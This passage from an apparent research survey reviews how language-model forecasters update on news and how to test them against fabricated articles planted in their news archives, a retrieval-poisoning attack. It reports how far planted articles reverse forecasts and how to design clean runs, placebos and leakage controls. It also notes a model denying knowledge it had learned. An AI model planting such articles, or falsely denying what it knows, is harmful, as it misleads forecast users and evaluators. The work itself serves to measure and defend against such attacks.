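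In practice, nobody knows the true fabrication rate, so a tester can seldom say that the right forecast was 0.33. The tester can be more confident about 0.57, the correct forecast for a report known to be genuine, because it doesn't depend on how common fakes are. A forecaster that goes above 0.57 has overreacted to the report's content, no matter how much weight it gave the source. If the forecast is between 0.33 and 0.57, the tester has to estimate the fabrication rate to judge whether the forecaster gave the source too much weight, and should state that estimate.

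The ceiling still requires the probabilities of 0.60 and 0.05, or at least their ratio. For a poll, past elections can supply the ratio, which is the share of eventual winners who had a lead of that size at that stage divided by the share of eventual losers who did. Most news has no such record, but the numbers can instead be taken from the model itself, as in *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025). *BASIL* studies sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users, and argues that a user's opinion is evidence, so some movement towards it can be rational. Measures that count every change of answer as a fault don't allow for this.

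Their method first obtains three probabilities from the model: that the outcome $X$ is true, that the evidence $E$ would appear if $X$ were true, and that $E$ would appear if $X$ were false. Bayes' rule then gives the forecast that these numbers imply:

$$P^*(X \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid X)\,P(X)}{P(E \mid X)\,P(X) + P(E \mid \text{not } X)\,(1 - P(X))}$$

This is the odds form rewritten for probabilities. The method measures error as the gap between the result and the probability the model gives after seeing the evidence. The method can be used before the outcome is known, which suits forecasting, where the outcome may be months away.

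But the comparison tests only whether the model's numbers are consistent with each other. A model that gave 0.60 and 0.05 for the merger report, as though nobody ever fabricated news, and then forecast 0.57 would have no error by this measure, even though it trusted the report far too much. So the model's estimates of how often reports are false need a separate check against outside information. Murphy's work gives another reason for caution, because asking the model directly for the logarithm of the likelihood ratio produced inflated values that often had the wrong sign.

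### How people depart from the standard

Psychologists have compared human judgments with Bayes' rule since the 1960s and have found that people sometimes revise their opinions too much and sometimes too little. The early experiments mostly found too little revision, an error called conservatism. Edwards (1968), in *Conservatism in human information processing*, reviewed studies in which people revised their opinions as evidence came in. Their revisions were orderly and usually proportional to the correct ones, but too small. He roughly estimated that people needed two to five observations to revise their opinions as much as they should have after one. He attributed most of this error to difficulty combining evidence, since people judged the meaning of each observation well enough by itself.

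A forecaster with this fault would do well in a badly designed attack test. If it made only a fifth to a half of the log-odds shift that each report warranted, a report known to be genuine would bring the merger forecast to between 0.15 and 0.28 instead of 0.57. A fake report would barely move the forecast either, and a tester who saw only that small shift might mistake it for scepticism.

Base-rate neglect can produce the opposite error. Tversky and Kahneman gave participants short descriptions of people supposedly drawn at random from a group of 100 professionals. They told some participants that the group contained 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told others the reverse. The odds that a given description belonged to an engineer should have been 5.4 times as high with 70 engineers as with 30, but the two sets of participants gave essentially the same probabilities.

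One description was meant to give no information about the person's job. It presented a 30-year-old married man with no children who was able, motivated and popular with colleagues. When participants had no description to read, they correctly gave the share of engineers in each group, 70% or 30%, as the probability that the person was an engineer. After reading this description, they said 50% in both conditions. They ignored the base rate even though the description had a likelihood ratio of 1. If a forecaster behaved the same way, an irrelevant article could substantially raise a forecast of 0.05 without making any claim in the attacker's favour.

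One bias may produce both underreaction and overreaction. In *Decision Under Conflict*, Tversky (1990) describes work with Dale Griffin that the two published in 1992. They proposed that people respond too much to the strength of evidence, meaning how extreme it is, and too little to its weight, meaning how much it deserves to count. In a letter of recommendation, the strength is how warmly the writer praises the candidate and the weight is how credible the writer is.

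Researchers tested 16 Stanford students with a coin that landed on one side three times out of five when spun. The students didn't know which side the coin favoured, and after seeing various results they gave the probability that it favoured heads. If the coin was equally likely to favour either side at the start, the correct answer depends only on the number of heads minus the number of tails.

| Heads | Tails | Correct probability | Median answer |
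|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 77% | 85% |
| 10 | 7 | 77% | 59.5% |
| 5 | 0 | 88% | 92.5% |
| 19 | 14 | 88% | 60% |

The students were too confident in three heads out of three, a small but extreme sample, and far too unsure of 19 heads out of 33, which is better evidence but looks unimpressive. In a statistical analysis of their answers, the proportion of heads had nearly six times as much influence as the sample size, whereas Bayes' rule would have given them equal influence. This bias should lead to underreaction when people see large samples of moderately strong evidence, as Edwards's participants typically did.

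A second coin experiment, with 40 students, varied the base rate, and one of its conditions is close to the merger example. The students learned that a type of coin had a 10% chance of favouring heads, and then saw seven heads in ten spins. The likelihood ratio was 5.1 and the correct answer was 36%, but the median answer was 60%. The median was also 60% when the coin had a 90% chance of favouring heads and the students saw five heads in ten spins, which is no evidence either way, so the correct answer was still 90%. Neglecting the base rate made the students overreact when the event was improbable to begin with and underreact when it was probable.

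These were small groups working on artificial problems, so the size of their errors shouldn't be expected to carry over to news articles, though the direction might. An invented poll from an unknown firm that shows a 12-point lead is strong evidence with little weight, the combination people overreacted to. An attacker can fabricate a dramatic claim as easily as a modest one, but a credible source is much harder to fake, so a reader who attends mainly to how dramatic a claim is will be easy to mislead.

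The same research includes an experiment on the two halves of the likelihood ratio. Fifty students judged which of two types of coin had produced a sample of seven heads in twelve spins. When the two types came up heads 60% and 50% of the time, the sample made the 60% type 54% probable. When they came up heads 60% and 25% of the time, it made the 60% type 95% probable, because a 25% coin would rarely produce so many heads. The students' median answers were 55% and 65%. They had mostly judged how well the sample fitted the type they were considering and given little thought to how well it fitted the alternative. A reader of the merger report who makes this mistake will notice that such a report is likely before a merger, but forget to ask how often one appears when no merger is coming, which is the probability that fabrication affects most.

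## How far language models move when they read news

To judge the effect of a planted article, a tester needs to know how far genuine news moves the same model. Since 2025, researchers have used several methods to measure how models respond to new information, and their results seem to conflict. Some found that models respond too little, others that they respond too much or drift towards their initial view.

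### Moving in the right direction

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, compared models with the human crowd on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' probabilities into a community forecast. They took yes/no questions with at least 100 individual forecasts and treated each new comment as a sign that something might have happened. For each comment, they searched the previous week's news and kept the most similar article. The resulting test set, EvolveCast, has 1,613 pairs of a question and a news item.

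Each model made one forecast from the question alone, with the date set to when the question opened. It made another after reading the article's title and headline, with the date set to when the article was published. The researchers compared the change between the two forecasts with the change in the crowd's forecast over the same period.

The researchers tested six small open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Three were DeepSeek-R1 versions of Qwen and Llama models, with extra training in step-by-step reasoning, and three were their ordinary counterparts. When the models stated probabilities, the change in their forecasts matched the direction of the crowd's change (up, down or unchanged) in only 22% to 35% of cases. Random guessing would match it a third of the time. The largest reasoning model matched the crowd 34% of the time when it stated probabilities, but 49% when the researchers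 asked only whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all.

The rating scale may explain part of that gap. The models rated each event from 1 to 10, but the scoring counted any change in the crowd's forecast, however small. If the crowd's forecast rose by one point, a model could match it only by raising its rating by a whole step.

It is also often unclear which way real news should move a forecast. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, avoided this problem by using everyday scenes and evidence with a known direction. Each of 240 items included a description of a scene, a statement about it, one extra sentence that made the statement more likely, and another that made it less likely. For example, wet ground and open umbrellas suggest rain, but learning of a water-splashing festival nearby makes rain less likely. Each model gave its probabilities with and without the extra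 sentence in separate conversations.

Jhang tested 15 setups, several of them with 2026 models, and all 15 moved in the expected direction, by 16 to 29 percentage points on average. Their responses to single sentences were less reliable. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol moved the right way 83% of the time and the wrong way 9% of the time, compared with 55% and 16% for the older and much smaller OLMo-2 7B. In the remaining cases the probability didn't change, sometimes because it started at 100% and couldn't rise.

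### How much of the evidence models use

Yuan and colleagues' scores don't establish their conclusion that models respond far too little to news. The typical gap between a model's change and the crowd's was about 0.15 to 0.16 (the square root of their mean squared error), but a model that moved too far would also have a large gap. As Jhang points out, Yuan and colleagues don't directly compare the size of the models' movements with the crowd's. They also rescaled the crowd's probabilities with a formula that leaves 50% at 0.50 but turns 90% into 0.70, which halves the apparent size of a rise from 50% to 90%.

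The crowd's forecast could also reflect everything that had happened since the question opened, while the model saw one headline. When the researchers gave the three reasoning models every news item collected since the opening date, the results didn't consistently improve, so a shortage of news can't be the whole explanation. With more items to read, the two larger models more often changed their forecasts when the crowd had not.

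There is more direct evidence of under-updating in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025). The researchers compared each model's updates with the updates that its own probabilities implied. In one example, a speaker's favourite author might be William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers reading social observers. For two possibilities $c_1$ and $c_2$ and a piece of evidence $x$, the two quantities are:

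$$\text{expected shift} = \ln\frac{P(x \mid c_1)}{P(x \mid c_2)}$$

$$\text{observed shift} = \ln\frac{P(c_1 \mid x)}{P(c_2 \mid x)} - \ln\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)}$$

Under Bayes' rule, observed and expected shifts are equal, so a plot of one against the other has a slope of 1. Imran and colleagues made 6,460 such comparisons per model, on models from five families, and every slope was below 1. In the ten models for which they list figures, the slopes ran from 0.30 to 0.48. In the merger example, a forecaster with slopes in that range would raise its forecast from 0.10 to between 0.19 and 0.27 after a report known to be genuine, instead of to 0.57. Edwards found a similar shortfall in people.

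Across all the models tested, larger size strongly predicted greater consistency. In Llama models, the correlation between expected and observed shifts rose from 0.66 at 1.2 billion parameters to 0.74 at 8 billion. The slope usually rose with size too, although it fell slightly in the GPT-2 family.

Part of the shortfall may come from the method. The researchers suspect it is related to their evidence phrases being far less probable than the possibilities those phrases pointed to. Random error in the expected shifts would also flatten the slope, even for a model that followed Bayes' rule exactly. All the models had only basic training on text, without the later training that turns a model into a chatbot, so their slopes may not apply to the models used in working forecasters.

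Strong evidence can produce much larger shifts. *AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that generates scientific hypotheses and tests them on existing data. It asks GPT-4o several times whether a hypothesis is true, then asks again after showing it the test results. The system pools both sets of answers with equal weight and records a surprise when the pooled average crosses 50%. If 20% of the first answers were "true", at least 80% of the later ones must be "true" to record a surprise. If those shares were probabilities, the shift would imply a likelihood ratio of at least 16.

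In tests on 21 datasets, this system found 5% to 29% more of these reversals than other search methods. Because it searches for reversals, the results don't show how often GPT-4o reverses its judgments in general. The reversals weren't necessarily overreactions, since a test result bears directly on a hypothesis. Experts in the relevant fields were also surprised by about two thirds of the discoveries the system counted as surprising.

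### Source wording and the form of the answer

Jhang also tested whether a sentence changes a model's probability less when it is attributed to someone else. One version of the prompt presented the new sentence as another thing the reader had learned, and the other introduced it with "Someone said that". The table gives the average change in probability, in percentage points, for five of the models.

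| Model | Supporting sentence, as fact | Supporting sentence, as hearsay | Opposing sentence, as fact | Opposing sentence, as hearsay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +25.9 | +23.3 | −24.7 | −16.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (high effort) | +27.9 | +24.9 | −28.7 | −23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +25.4 | +24.0 | −18.6 | −13.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | +15.9 | +15.0 | −21.3 | −18.3 |
| OLMo-2 7B | +14.4 | +4.7 | −25.6 | −25.7 |

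Hearsay reduced the average movement by 2 to 9 points in 13 of the 15 setups, and by less than a point or not at all in the other two. The three commercial models in the table still moved about 79% to 86% as far when the information came from an unnamed speaker. That may be reasonable for everyday scenes, where people seldom have a reason to lie, but these results don't show how much the same models would discount an anonymous claim about an election or a merger.

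The discount also depended on whether the hearsay made the statement more or less likely. GPT-6.1 Sol discounted hearsay mainly when it made the statement less likely, and OLMo-2 only when it made the statement more likely. Jhang noticed this pattern after seeing the results, so it needs confirmation. If the pattern holds for news, an attacker could find it easier to move a given model's forecast in one direction than the other.

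In some models, the answer format mattered more than the wording. Instead of a single probability, Jhang asked for five estimates with weights and took their weighted average. Extreme answers (5% or below, or 95% or above) fell from 25% to 14% of GPT-6.1 Sol's answers and from 42% to 5% of OLMo-2's. The average movement also shrank, by only 2.5 points for GPT-6.1 Sol but by 43% for Qwen3-8B and 68% for OLMo-2. A tester using the five-estimate format would conclude that OLMo-2 barely responds to evidence, while the single-answer format gives an average movement of 20 points on the same items.

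Jhang's five estimates came from a single reply, so each could influence the next. Halawi and colleagues instead ran a forecaster several times and averaged the results.

### Drift towards the starting view

A forecast can also move without any news. In *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025), the researchers tracked how a model's probability changed as it reasoned through a question. A sound forecaster's starting probability shouldn't predict which way it will move, because anybody who expects to become more confident later has a reason to be more confident now. The researchers tested this by fitting a line across many questions:

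$$\text{change in belief} = \beta_1 \times \text{starting belief} + \beta_0 + \text{error}$$

The Martingale Score is $\beta_1$, and it should be zero. If it is positive, models that lean towards "yes" or "no" tend to move further in the same direction. The team used GPT-4o to rate the probability expressed at every step of each piece of reasoning.

Researchers tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two Llama 4 models on forecasting questions, contested opinions and decisions about whether to accept academic papers. When the models reasoned step by step, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject had positive scores, meaning that higher starting estimates tended to gain relative to lower ones. Forecasting had the smallest average score, 0.037. At that rate, a forecast starting at 80% would gain about two percentage points over one starting at 20% with each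 step of reasoning, and the effect could build up over a long answer. When two copies of a model debated each forecasting question instead, no score differed clearly from zero.

The setups with scores further from zero also made less accurate forecasts, so the drift probably wasn't just a harmless correction to first answers that were too cautious.

The drift is a different fault from under-updating, because a model could ignore most of an article and still reason its way to a more extreme forecast. He and colleagues studied only the models' own reasoning and did not supply news partway through, so their score doesn't measure how far an article would move a forecast. If a planted article changed a model's initial estimate, further reasoning might enlarge the shift, but their experiments don't test this.

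### A market price in the prompt

Some forecasters see a prediction-market price alongside the news, which gives them a starting forecast. Yang and colleagues gave the same news and the latest Kalshi prices to 23 models from 2025 or earlier. Most forecasts stayed close to the price but were less extreme. Llama 4 Scout rarely gave forecasts near 100% even when the market price was that high, while GPT-5 and Grok 4 followed the price more closely.

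The researchers attribute this caution to the extra news sources, but they show it only for markets that resolved "yes". In those markets, a forecast below the price could reflect a pull towards 50% or a general lean towards "no". Results from markets that resolved "no" would help distinguish the two.

In a separate comparison on 100 events, models given only the price were almost as accurate on average as models given both the price and the news. Adding the news mainly made their accuracy more consistent. A planted article should move a forecast less if the model stays close to a price it was given, so shifts measured with a price in the prompt aren't comparable with shifts measured without one.

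A model may give a market price too little weight even when the price is in its prompt. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Future Language*, tested GPT-5.1 on 856 Kalshi markets about whether a company would use a particular word in its next earnings call, where managers discuss results with investors. The model forecast seven days before each call. The researchers varied what it read and what they told it to do with the price.

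| What the forecast used | Brier score |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.264 |
| News | 0.237 |
| Transcript of the previous call | 0.204 |
| News and transcript | 0.199 |
| News, transcript and price, with no instruction about the price | 0.167 |
| News, transcript and price, with an instruction to start from the price and revise it | 0.147 |
| Market price alone, without the model | 0.140 |
| 70% market price, 30% the instructed forecast | 0.139 |

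Even when given the market price, GPT-5.1 scored clearly worse than the price itself without the instruction, so it must have moved too far from the price or in the wrong direction. The instruction, which Kim and colleagues call market-conditioned prompting, removed most of this loss without adding any information. Researchers have also tested a similar instruction, to start from a base rate, under attack.

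The mixture in the last row keeps 30% of the remaining gap between the model's forecast and the market price. If the market gives 45% and the model raises this to 80%, the mixture gives 55.5%. Kim and colleagues found that a weight of around 70% on the price worked best, which suggests that GPT-5.1 still moved too far from the price after the instruction. Murphy's best discount for search results, 0.35, was similar, although it applied to log-odds. The mixture's advantage over the price alone is only 0.001, too small to show that the model added anything useful to the market price.

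The same approach may not work with weaker models. Yuan and colleagues also put the human crowd's forecast in the prompt and saw no measurable improvement. They tested much smaller models than GPT-5.1, and their approach was closer to supplying the price without an instruction.

### Why the results differ

The studies differ in what they used as a standard and in whether the model could see a starting forecast.

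| Study | Models | Starting forecast in view | Standard of comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Six open models, up to 8 billion parameters | No | The crowd's change | Poor match; too little movement claimed |
| Imran and colleagues | Five families, up to about 15 billion parameters | No | The model's own probabilities | Too little movement |
| Jhang | 15 setups, including 2026 models | No | Known direction, no correct size | Right way on average |
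| Agarwal and colleagues | GPT-4o | No | The model's earlier answers | Some complete reversals |
| He and colleagues | Six models from 2024 and 2025 | Yes, in its own reasoning | No link between start and change | Drift towards the starting view |
| Yang and colleagues | 23 models from 2025 or earlier | Yes, a market price | The market price | Less extreme than the market |
| Kim and colleagues | GPT-5.1 | Yes, a market price | Actual outcomes | Too far from the price |

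The starting point probably explains much of the contrast between Yuan's and Kim's results. In EvolveCast, the first forecast dates from before the news, so the model should change its forecast when it reads the article. A market price already reflects any public news that traders have read. A model that starts from the price and then reacts to the same news counts it twice, so a change that would be too small in EvolveCast could be too large when the starting point is a market price. The price doesn't reflect a planted article that traders haven't seen, but the model can't check this directly.

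The strength of the evidence may also matter. Imran's phrases were often faint hints, while AutoDiscovery supplied test results on the exact hypothesis. Griffin and Tversky's coin experiments showed that people underreact to some kinds of evidence and overreact to others, and models may do the same. None of these studies tests this directly by giving a forecaster both weak and strong news on the same questions.

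It is harder to tell whether stating the starting forecast first makes a model revise it less. In four of the studies, the model never saw its earlier answer, so it made a second forecast from different information rather than revising the first. The same is usually true when a clean run is compared with an attacked one. A study by He and colleagues found drift when the earlier reasoning was visible, but included no matching condition in which it was hidden.

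The evidence is strongest for the effects of elicitation and instructions, because Jhang and Kim changed them while keeping the questions the same. Asking for five estimates instead of one reduced OLMo-2's movement by two thirds. AutoDiscovery's method could exaggerate movement, because a model that leans only slightly towards "true" may still answer "true" almost every time. A small change of belief around 50% could look like a complete reversal.

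Only Jhang tested 2026 models, and those experiments don't repeat any of the other tests. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash all moved in the right direction on average, but the everyday scenes have no correct probabilities, so they can't show whether these models still under-update. Jhang ran the models inside software tools with hidden instructions, but eight setups without such tools also moved in the right direction. Imran's results suggest that larger models should respond more fully to evidence, but the largest model in that study had about 15 billion parameters, and the trend may not continue in much larger models with further training.

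## Setting up a test: questions, clean forecasts and controls

A test of a forecast-shifting attack compares a forecaster's answers with and without a planted article. The answers can differ for reasons other than the article's false claim. Forecasts vary from run to run, an extra article can have an effect whatever its content, and a carelessly built archive can reveal the outcome. A tester has to measure or rule out each of these before attributing a shift to the attack.

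### Two studies of planted news

Two studies from late 2026 planted fabricated news in the archives that forecasters search. Lu and Zhang (September) tested three versions of Halawi and colleagues' pipeline. Two run on Qwen2.5 7B. The plain version reads up to ten articles per question, while the "calibrated" version reads up to five, applies a stricter relevance filter and is instructed to give base rates more weight. The third is the plain version running on Hermes 3 8B.

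In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, from November, Zeyu Zhang and Bradly Stadie tested models from five companies in eight forecasting systems. Five systems search once and read five short passages, and a sixth repeats this eight times and takes the median. The other two re-implement deployed systems. In one, based on *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report Stadie co-wrote, ten agents search separately and a supervisor reviews their forecasts. The other, based on xAI's entry on the ForecastBench leaderboard, averages eight independent runs.

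| | Lu and Zhang | *One Fabrication Is Enough* |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 500 yes/no questions from forecasting platforms | 183 on stock returns, 308 yes/no questions, mostly from prediction markets |
| Period | July 2024 to August 2025 | February to August 2026 |
| News archive | 17.4 million articles | Nine archives of 2,867 to 4,521 passages |
| Models | Qwen2.5 7B, Hermes 3 8B | GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.7 Flash, GLM-5.3 Flash, Grok 4.20, Claude Sonnet 5 |
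| Planted articles per question | Five in the main test | One in the main test |
| Controls | Second clean run, placebo articles | Second clean run, genuine article |

The stock questions ask for a percentage return, not a probability. A forecast of +1.4% counts as "up" and −2.4% as "down", so the dividing line is zero instead of 0.5. These forecasts can show a reversal but not a shift in probability or log-odds.

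The studies also differ in how the article reaches the model. Lu and Zhang added their articles to the archive and let the forecaster search as usual. The November study did this too, but in separate runs it placed the article at the top of what the model read. Those runs show how the model responds to the article regardless of whether the search would have found it.

### Choosing resolved questions

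Both studies used questions with known outcomes to avoid waiting months for answers, but the fact that a question was included can reveal its answer. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, cite a 2021 question on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A forecaster that knows it is being tested in 2025 can infer that the answer is "no", because she would not have turned 100 until 2026, so a "yes" could not yet have been confirmed. They found that at least 3.8% of Halawi and colleagues' questions had resolved early in this way. They propose keeping a question only if every possible answer could have been verified by the time of the test.

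The starting probability of each question also matters because an improbable event needs much stronger evidence to reach 50%. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie required the Polymarket and Kalshi questions to have a market price between 0.05 and 0.95 on the forecast date and an outcome within 45 days. They allowed no more than a third of the questions in each subject to have a price below 0.15 or above 0.85. Lu and Zhang set no such limits, and their sample includes a question on whether Nice would win the French football league, which the market priced at 1%.

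Questions can also drop out because their fabricated articles are unusable. For the later prediction-market questions, the November study drafted 230 fabricated articles and approved 188. The other 42 failed checks, such as those for direction and consistency with genuine news, or remained undecided. The results therefore cover only questions with a usable article, and the rate across all questions might be lower.

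The approved articles must not answer the question, or the test becomes a factoid attack. The November study banned articles that stated the outcome, though one was included anyway. Lu and Zhang also told their article-writing model not to claim that the question had been settled. But the attack article they print, for a question on whether the cryptocurrency company Tether would become insolvent in 2025, reports that Tether has filed for bankruptcy. A forecaster that believed the article would be nearly certain of the answer.

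### Keeping later news out of the archive

A forecaster tested on past questions should see only what people could have read on the forecast date. If later information gets into the test, this is called temporal leakage. Many researchers have tried to prevent it by searching the live web with a date filter, but *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that these filters often fail. The researchers searched for evidence on about 390 resolved questions, with the filter set to the day each question opened. For 71% of questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page contained later information that strongly suggested the answer. At least one page revealed the answer outright for 41% of questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. A language model rated the pages, and its scores matched those of human readers on 76% of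 134 pages.

The leaks came from several sources. A missile-tracking page first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023, and an article from 2016 had a link in its margin to news of a launch in December 2023. Another page was labeled as last updated in 2020 but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. Omissions can also leak information, since a forecaster who sees a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran that runs to 2025 and mentions no war can infer that none broke out.

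Leaked pages made forecasts much more accurate. On 93 questions for which Google had returned a page with the answer, an open model's Brier score was 0.242 when it read only leak-free pages and 0.108 when it read the pages with major leaks.

Leakage could also make a forecaster look harder to attack than it is. Suppose a clean forecast would be 0.40, the event did not happen, and leaked information lowers the forecast to 0.20. A planted article that the model treats as having a likelihood ratio of 2 would raise the clean forecast to 0.57, a reversal, but would raise the contaminated forecast only to 0.33. If the attacker were pushing towards the true outcome, the leak would help the attack instead.

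A frozen archive, a fixed collection of dated text, avoids most of these problems. Lu and Zhang dated each article by when a web crawler saved it, because the publishers' own dates ran from 1995 to 2029. Their forecasters could retrieve only articles saved in the 60 days before the forecast date. Lu and Zhang checked 10,000 retrieved articles and found none outside that window. Each archive in *One Fabrication Is Enough* holds two weeks of news, and the researchers removed passages that stated a later outcome. *FutureSim* (2026), a test environment that replays past news to forecasting agents, also uses a stored collection of 7.36 million articles, after its developers found faults in the date filters of search services.

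Freezing the archive also helps an attack test because the clean and attacked runs can draw on exactly the same genuine news, whereas the live web might change between them. However, as *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) points out, the coverage of a small snapshot no longer matches the web that agents search in practice. A planted article has far fewer competitors in an archive of 3,000 passages than it would have online, so the share of runs in which a search finds it may be different online.

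### Keeping the outcome out of the model's memory

A perfect archive doesn't help if the model learned the outcome in training. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested nine models on 477 questions and found that instructing them to ignore later knowledge did not make them behave like models that really lacked it.

Even partial memory can distort a score, as Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show with a simple model. If memory pulls an honest forecast $f$ a fraction $w$ of the way towards the outcome $o$, the forecast becomes $(1-w)f + wo$, and its Brier score becomes

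$$(1-w)^2 (f-o)^2$$

When $w$ is one half, the score falls to a quarter of its honest value, so half recall gives three quarters of the benefit of full recall.

The usual check for leakage is whether a model does better on questions from before its training cutoff than on later ones. Zhang and Stadie found this check unreliable. They tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, and split the questions into an earlier and a later half. Four of the five did better on the earlier half, as if there were leakage, although none could have seen the outcomes. Models legitimately know more about events close to their cutoff. To measure leakage, testers need a further check, such as comparing the model with one that has an earlier cutoff, or looking for a sudden change in accuracy exactly at the cutoff.

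A simpler option is to use questions that resolved after the model came out. Paleka and colleagues recommend going by the release date because developers' stated training cutoffs are only approximate. Lu and Zhang used training cutoffs and report that all their forecast dates came later. Before running the stock tests, the November study asked each model about 20 dated events from 2026, and every model answered "unknown" to all of them. These answers suggest that the models had not seen the events, but they are not proof, because a model may deny knowing something it has learned. In one of Paleka and colleagues' examples, a version of GPT-4o denied knowing about a meeting in November 2023, then gave its exact date once the prompt said its knowledge extended to that month, though they add that it could have guessed the date from earlier reports.

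In another check on resolved market questions, Grok 4.20 stated the correct outcome of one question. The study's main result on market questions did not change when that question and four with faulty articles were excluded. A tester could also look for knowledge of later events in the model's explanations. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes a method that splits an explanation into claims and traces each to a date.

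### Checking the clean forecasts

A tester also needs to check how good the clean forecasts are. When given news, even Lu and Zhang's best forecaster, the calibrated version of Qwen, had a Brier score of 0.184, worse than the 0.127 for a constant forecast of 0.15. Hermes scored 0.226, and plain Qwen scored 0.250, no better than a constant forecast of 0.5.

News made these small models less accurate. Without it, plain Qwen scored 0.159 and Hermes 0.192. It did help them rank likely events above unlikely ones, so the main fault was that their probabilities were too high. Their forecasts averaged 0.20 with no articles and 0.46 with three to five, as if coverage itself were a sign that the event would happen. Current forecasting models seem to use news much better. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) found in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* that retrieval improved the Brier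 score of all eight recent models they tested, and the leading ones matched the market on 54 Polymarket questions.

A forecaster that starts too high is also easier to push past 50%. On the Nice question, plain Qwen's clean forecast was 25%, while the market price was 1%. Raising a forecast from 25% to 50% takes a likelihood ratio of only 3 from the planted articles, compared with 99 when starting from 1%. The forecaster reversed on this question, but that is little evidence of how one that started near the market price would have responded.

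The stock forecasts in *One Fabrication Is Enough* have a different weakness. They got the direction right 48% of the time, no better than chance. Stock movements over a few days are very hard to predict, so this doesn't reflect badly on the models. It is also some evidence against temporal leakage, since a model with access to the outcomes should have done much better. But an attack that reverses these forecasts leaves them about as accurate as before. The stock questions can show how readily a model follows an article, while the market questions better show how an attack affects forecasts that were informative to begin with.

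Many of the stock forecasts were also close to zero. The researchers set a threshold for the smallest move a user would act on, such as 0.5 percentage points for a one-day return and 1.5 for a five-day return. In an experiment on 41 stock questions, 68% of the clean forecasts were below this threshold. A change from +0.2% to −0.1% counts as a reversal even though neither forecast would lead a user to trade. These small forecasts don't account for the attack's success, because a fabricated article still reversed about three quarters of the larger opposing forecasts.

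### A second clean run

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question and articles can produce different forecasts. Running the clean forecaster twice measures this variation, called the noise floor, which could otherwise be mistaken for the effect of an attack. Lu and Zhang did this with plain Qwen and found that forecasts changed by an average of 0.06 in either direction, with 12% crossing 50%.

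The noise floor depends heavily on how close the forecasts are to 0.5. A change of 0.06 can move a forecast of 0.47 across that threshold, but not one of 0.20. This probably explains why the two noise floors in *One Fabrication Is Enough* differ. A second clean run reversed 17% of the stock forecasts that had opposed the attacker's direction (95% confidence interval 11% to 23%), while the floor on the market questions was only 5%.

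The researchers obtained the 5% without a separate clean run, by counting reversals in the runs where the fabricated article was in the archive but the search didn't return it. This method uses data the tester already has, but it leaves out every run in which the search found the article, and forecasts on those questions may have been more or less stable. The same method gave 20% on stock questions, close to the 17% from the second run.

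A tester must also calculate the floor on the same forecasts as the attack. Reversal rates count only forecasts that start on the side opposite the attacker's, and some of those are there by chance. Suppose a forecaster's answers to one question vary around 0.52 and the first clean run gives 0.48. The question now counts as a target for an attack towards "yes", but a second clean run would probably come out above 0.5. A floor averaged over all forecasts, including those already on the attacker's side, would miss part of this effect.

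Taking the average or median of several forecasts reduces the noise. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, a plain re-run changed 18% of decisions (up, down or too small to act on) for a system that forecasts once, but 9% for one that takes the median of eight forecasts. Averaging also improved accuracy in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), where the average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts had a Brier score of 0.142, compared with 0.152 for a single forecast. In the *AIA Forecaster* report, scores based on one forecast per question varied considerably even with 1,610 questions.

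If the real system makes a single forecast, the attack test should too, but the tester can still repeat the clean run several times to get a steadier floor. This costs little for simple systems. In the November study, one forecast cost about $0.003 with a single search and $0.26 with the AIA design.

### Placebo articles

A second clean run shows how much forecasts change by chance, but the attacked forecaster has also received extra articles. To measure that effect, Lu and Zhang added five placebo articles per question. They had the same model that wrote the attack articles write these, with instructions to give equal weight to both sides. (The November study uses "placebo" for a second clean run, so its 17% isn't a placebo result in this sense.)

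| Forecaster | Average change in probability | Crossed 50% upwards | Crossed 50% downwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Qwen | +0.036 | 30% | 17% |
| Calibrated Qwen | +0.070 | 23% | 24% |
| Hermes | +0.029 | 32% | 29% |

These placebo rates are well above the 12% from the second clean run. They also differ by direction, at least for plain Qwen, so the baseline for each attack should be the placebo rate in the same direction.

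With five attack articles pushing towards "yes", plain Qwen reversed 74% of the forecasts that had been below 50%. The placebo moved 30% of such forecasts upwards:

$$74\% - 30\% = 44 \text{ percentage points}$$

The 44 points estimate how much the slant of the articles added. The tester shouldn't subtract the 12% noise floor as well, because the placebo's 30% already includes random variation. Slanted content may be able to sway more than 44% of forecasts. If every forecast that crossed under the placebo would also have crossed under the attack, the slant reversed 44 of the 70 forecasts in every hundred that didn't cross under the placebo, or 63%.

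Subtracting the placebo's effect matters even more when the attacker always pushes against the clean forecast, as in another of Lu and Zhang's tests. The placebo raised plain Qwen's forecasts by only 0.036 on average. But the raw shift in that test was 0.286 and the net shift was 0.195, which implies that the placebo moved forecasts 0.091 away from the side they started on. Random variation would produce some of this movement, since forecasts that were extreme by chance tend to be less extreme when repeated. The placebo articles may also have pulled forecasts towards the middle by presenting both sides as equally strong.

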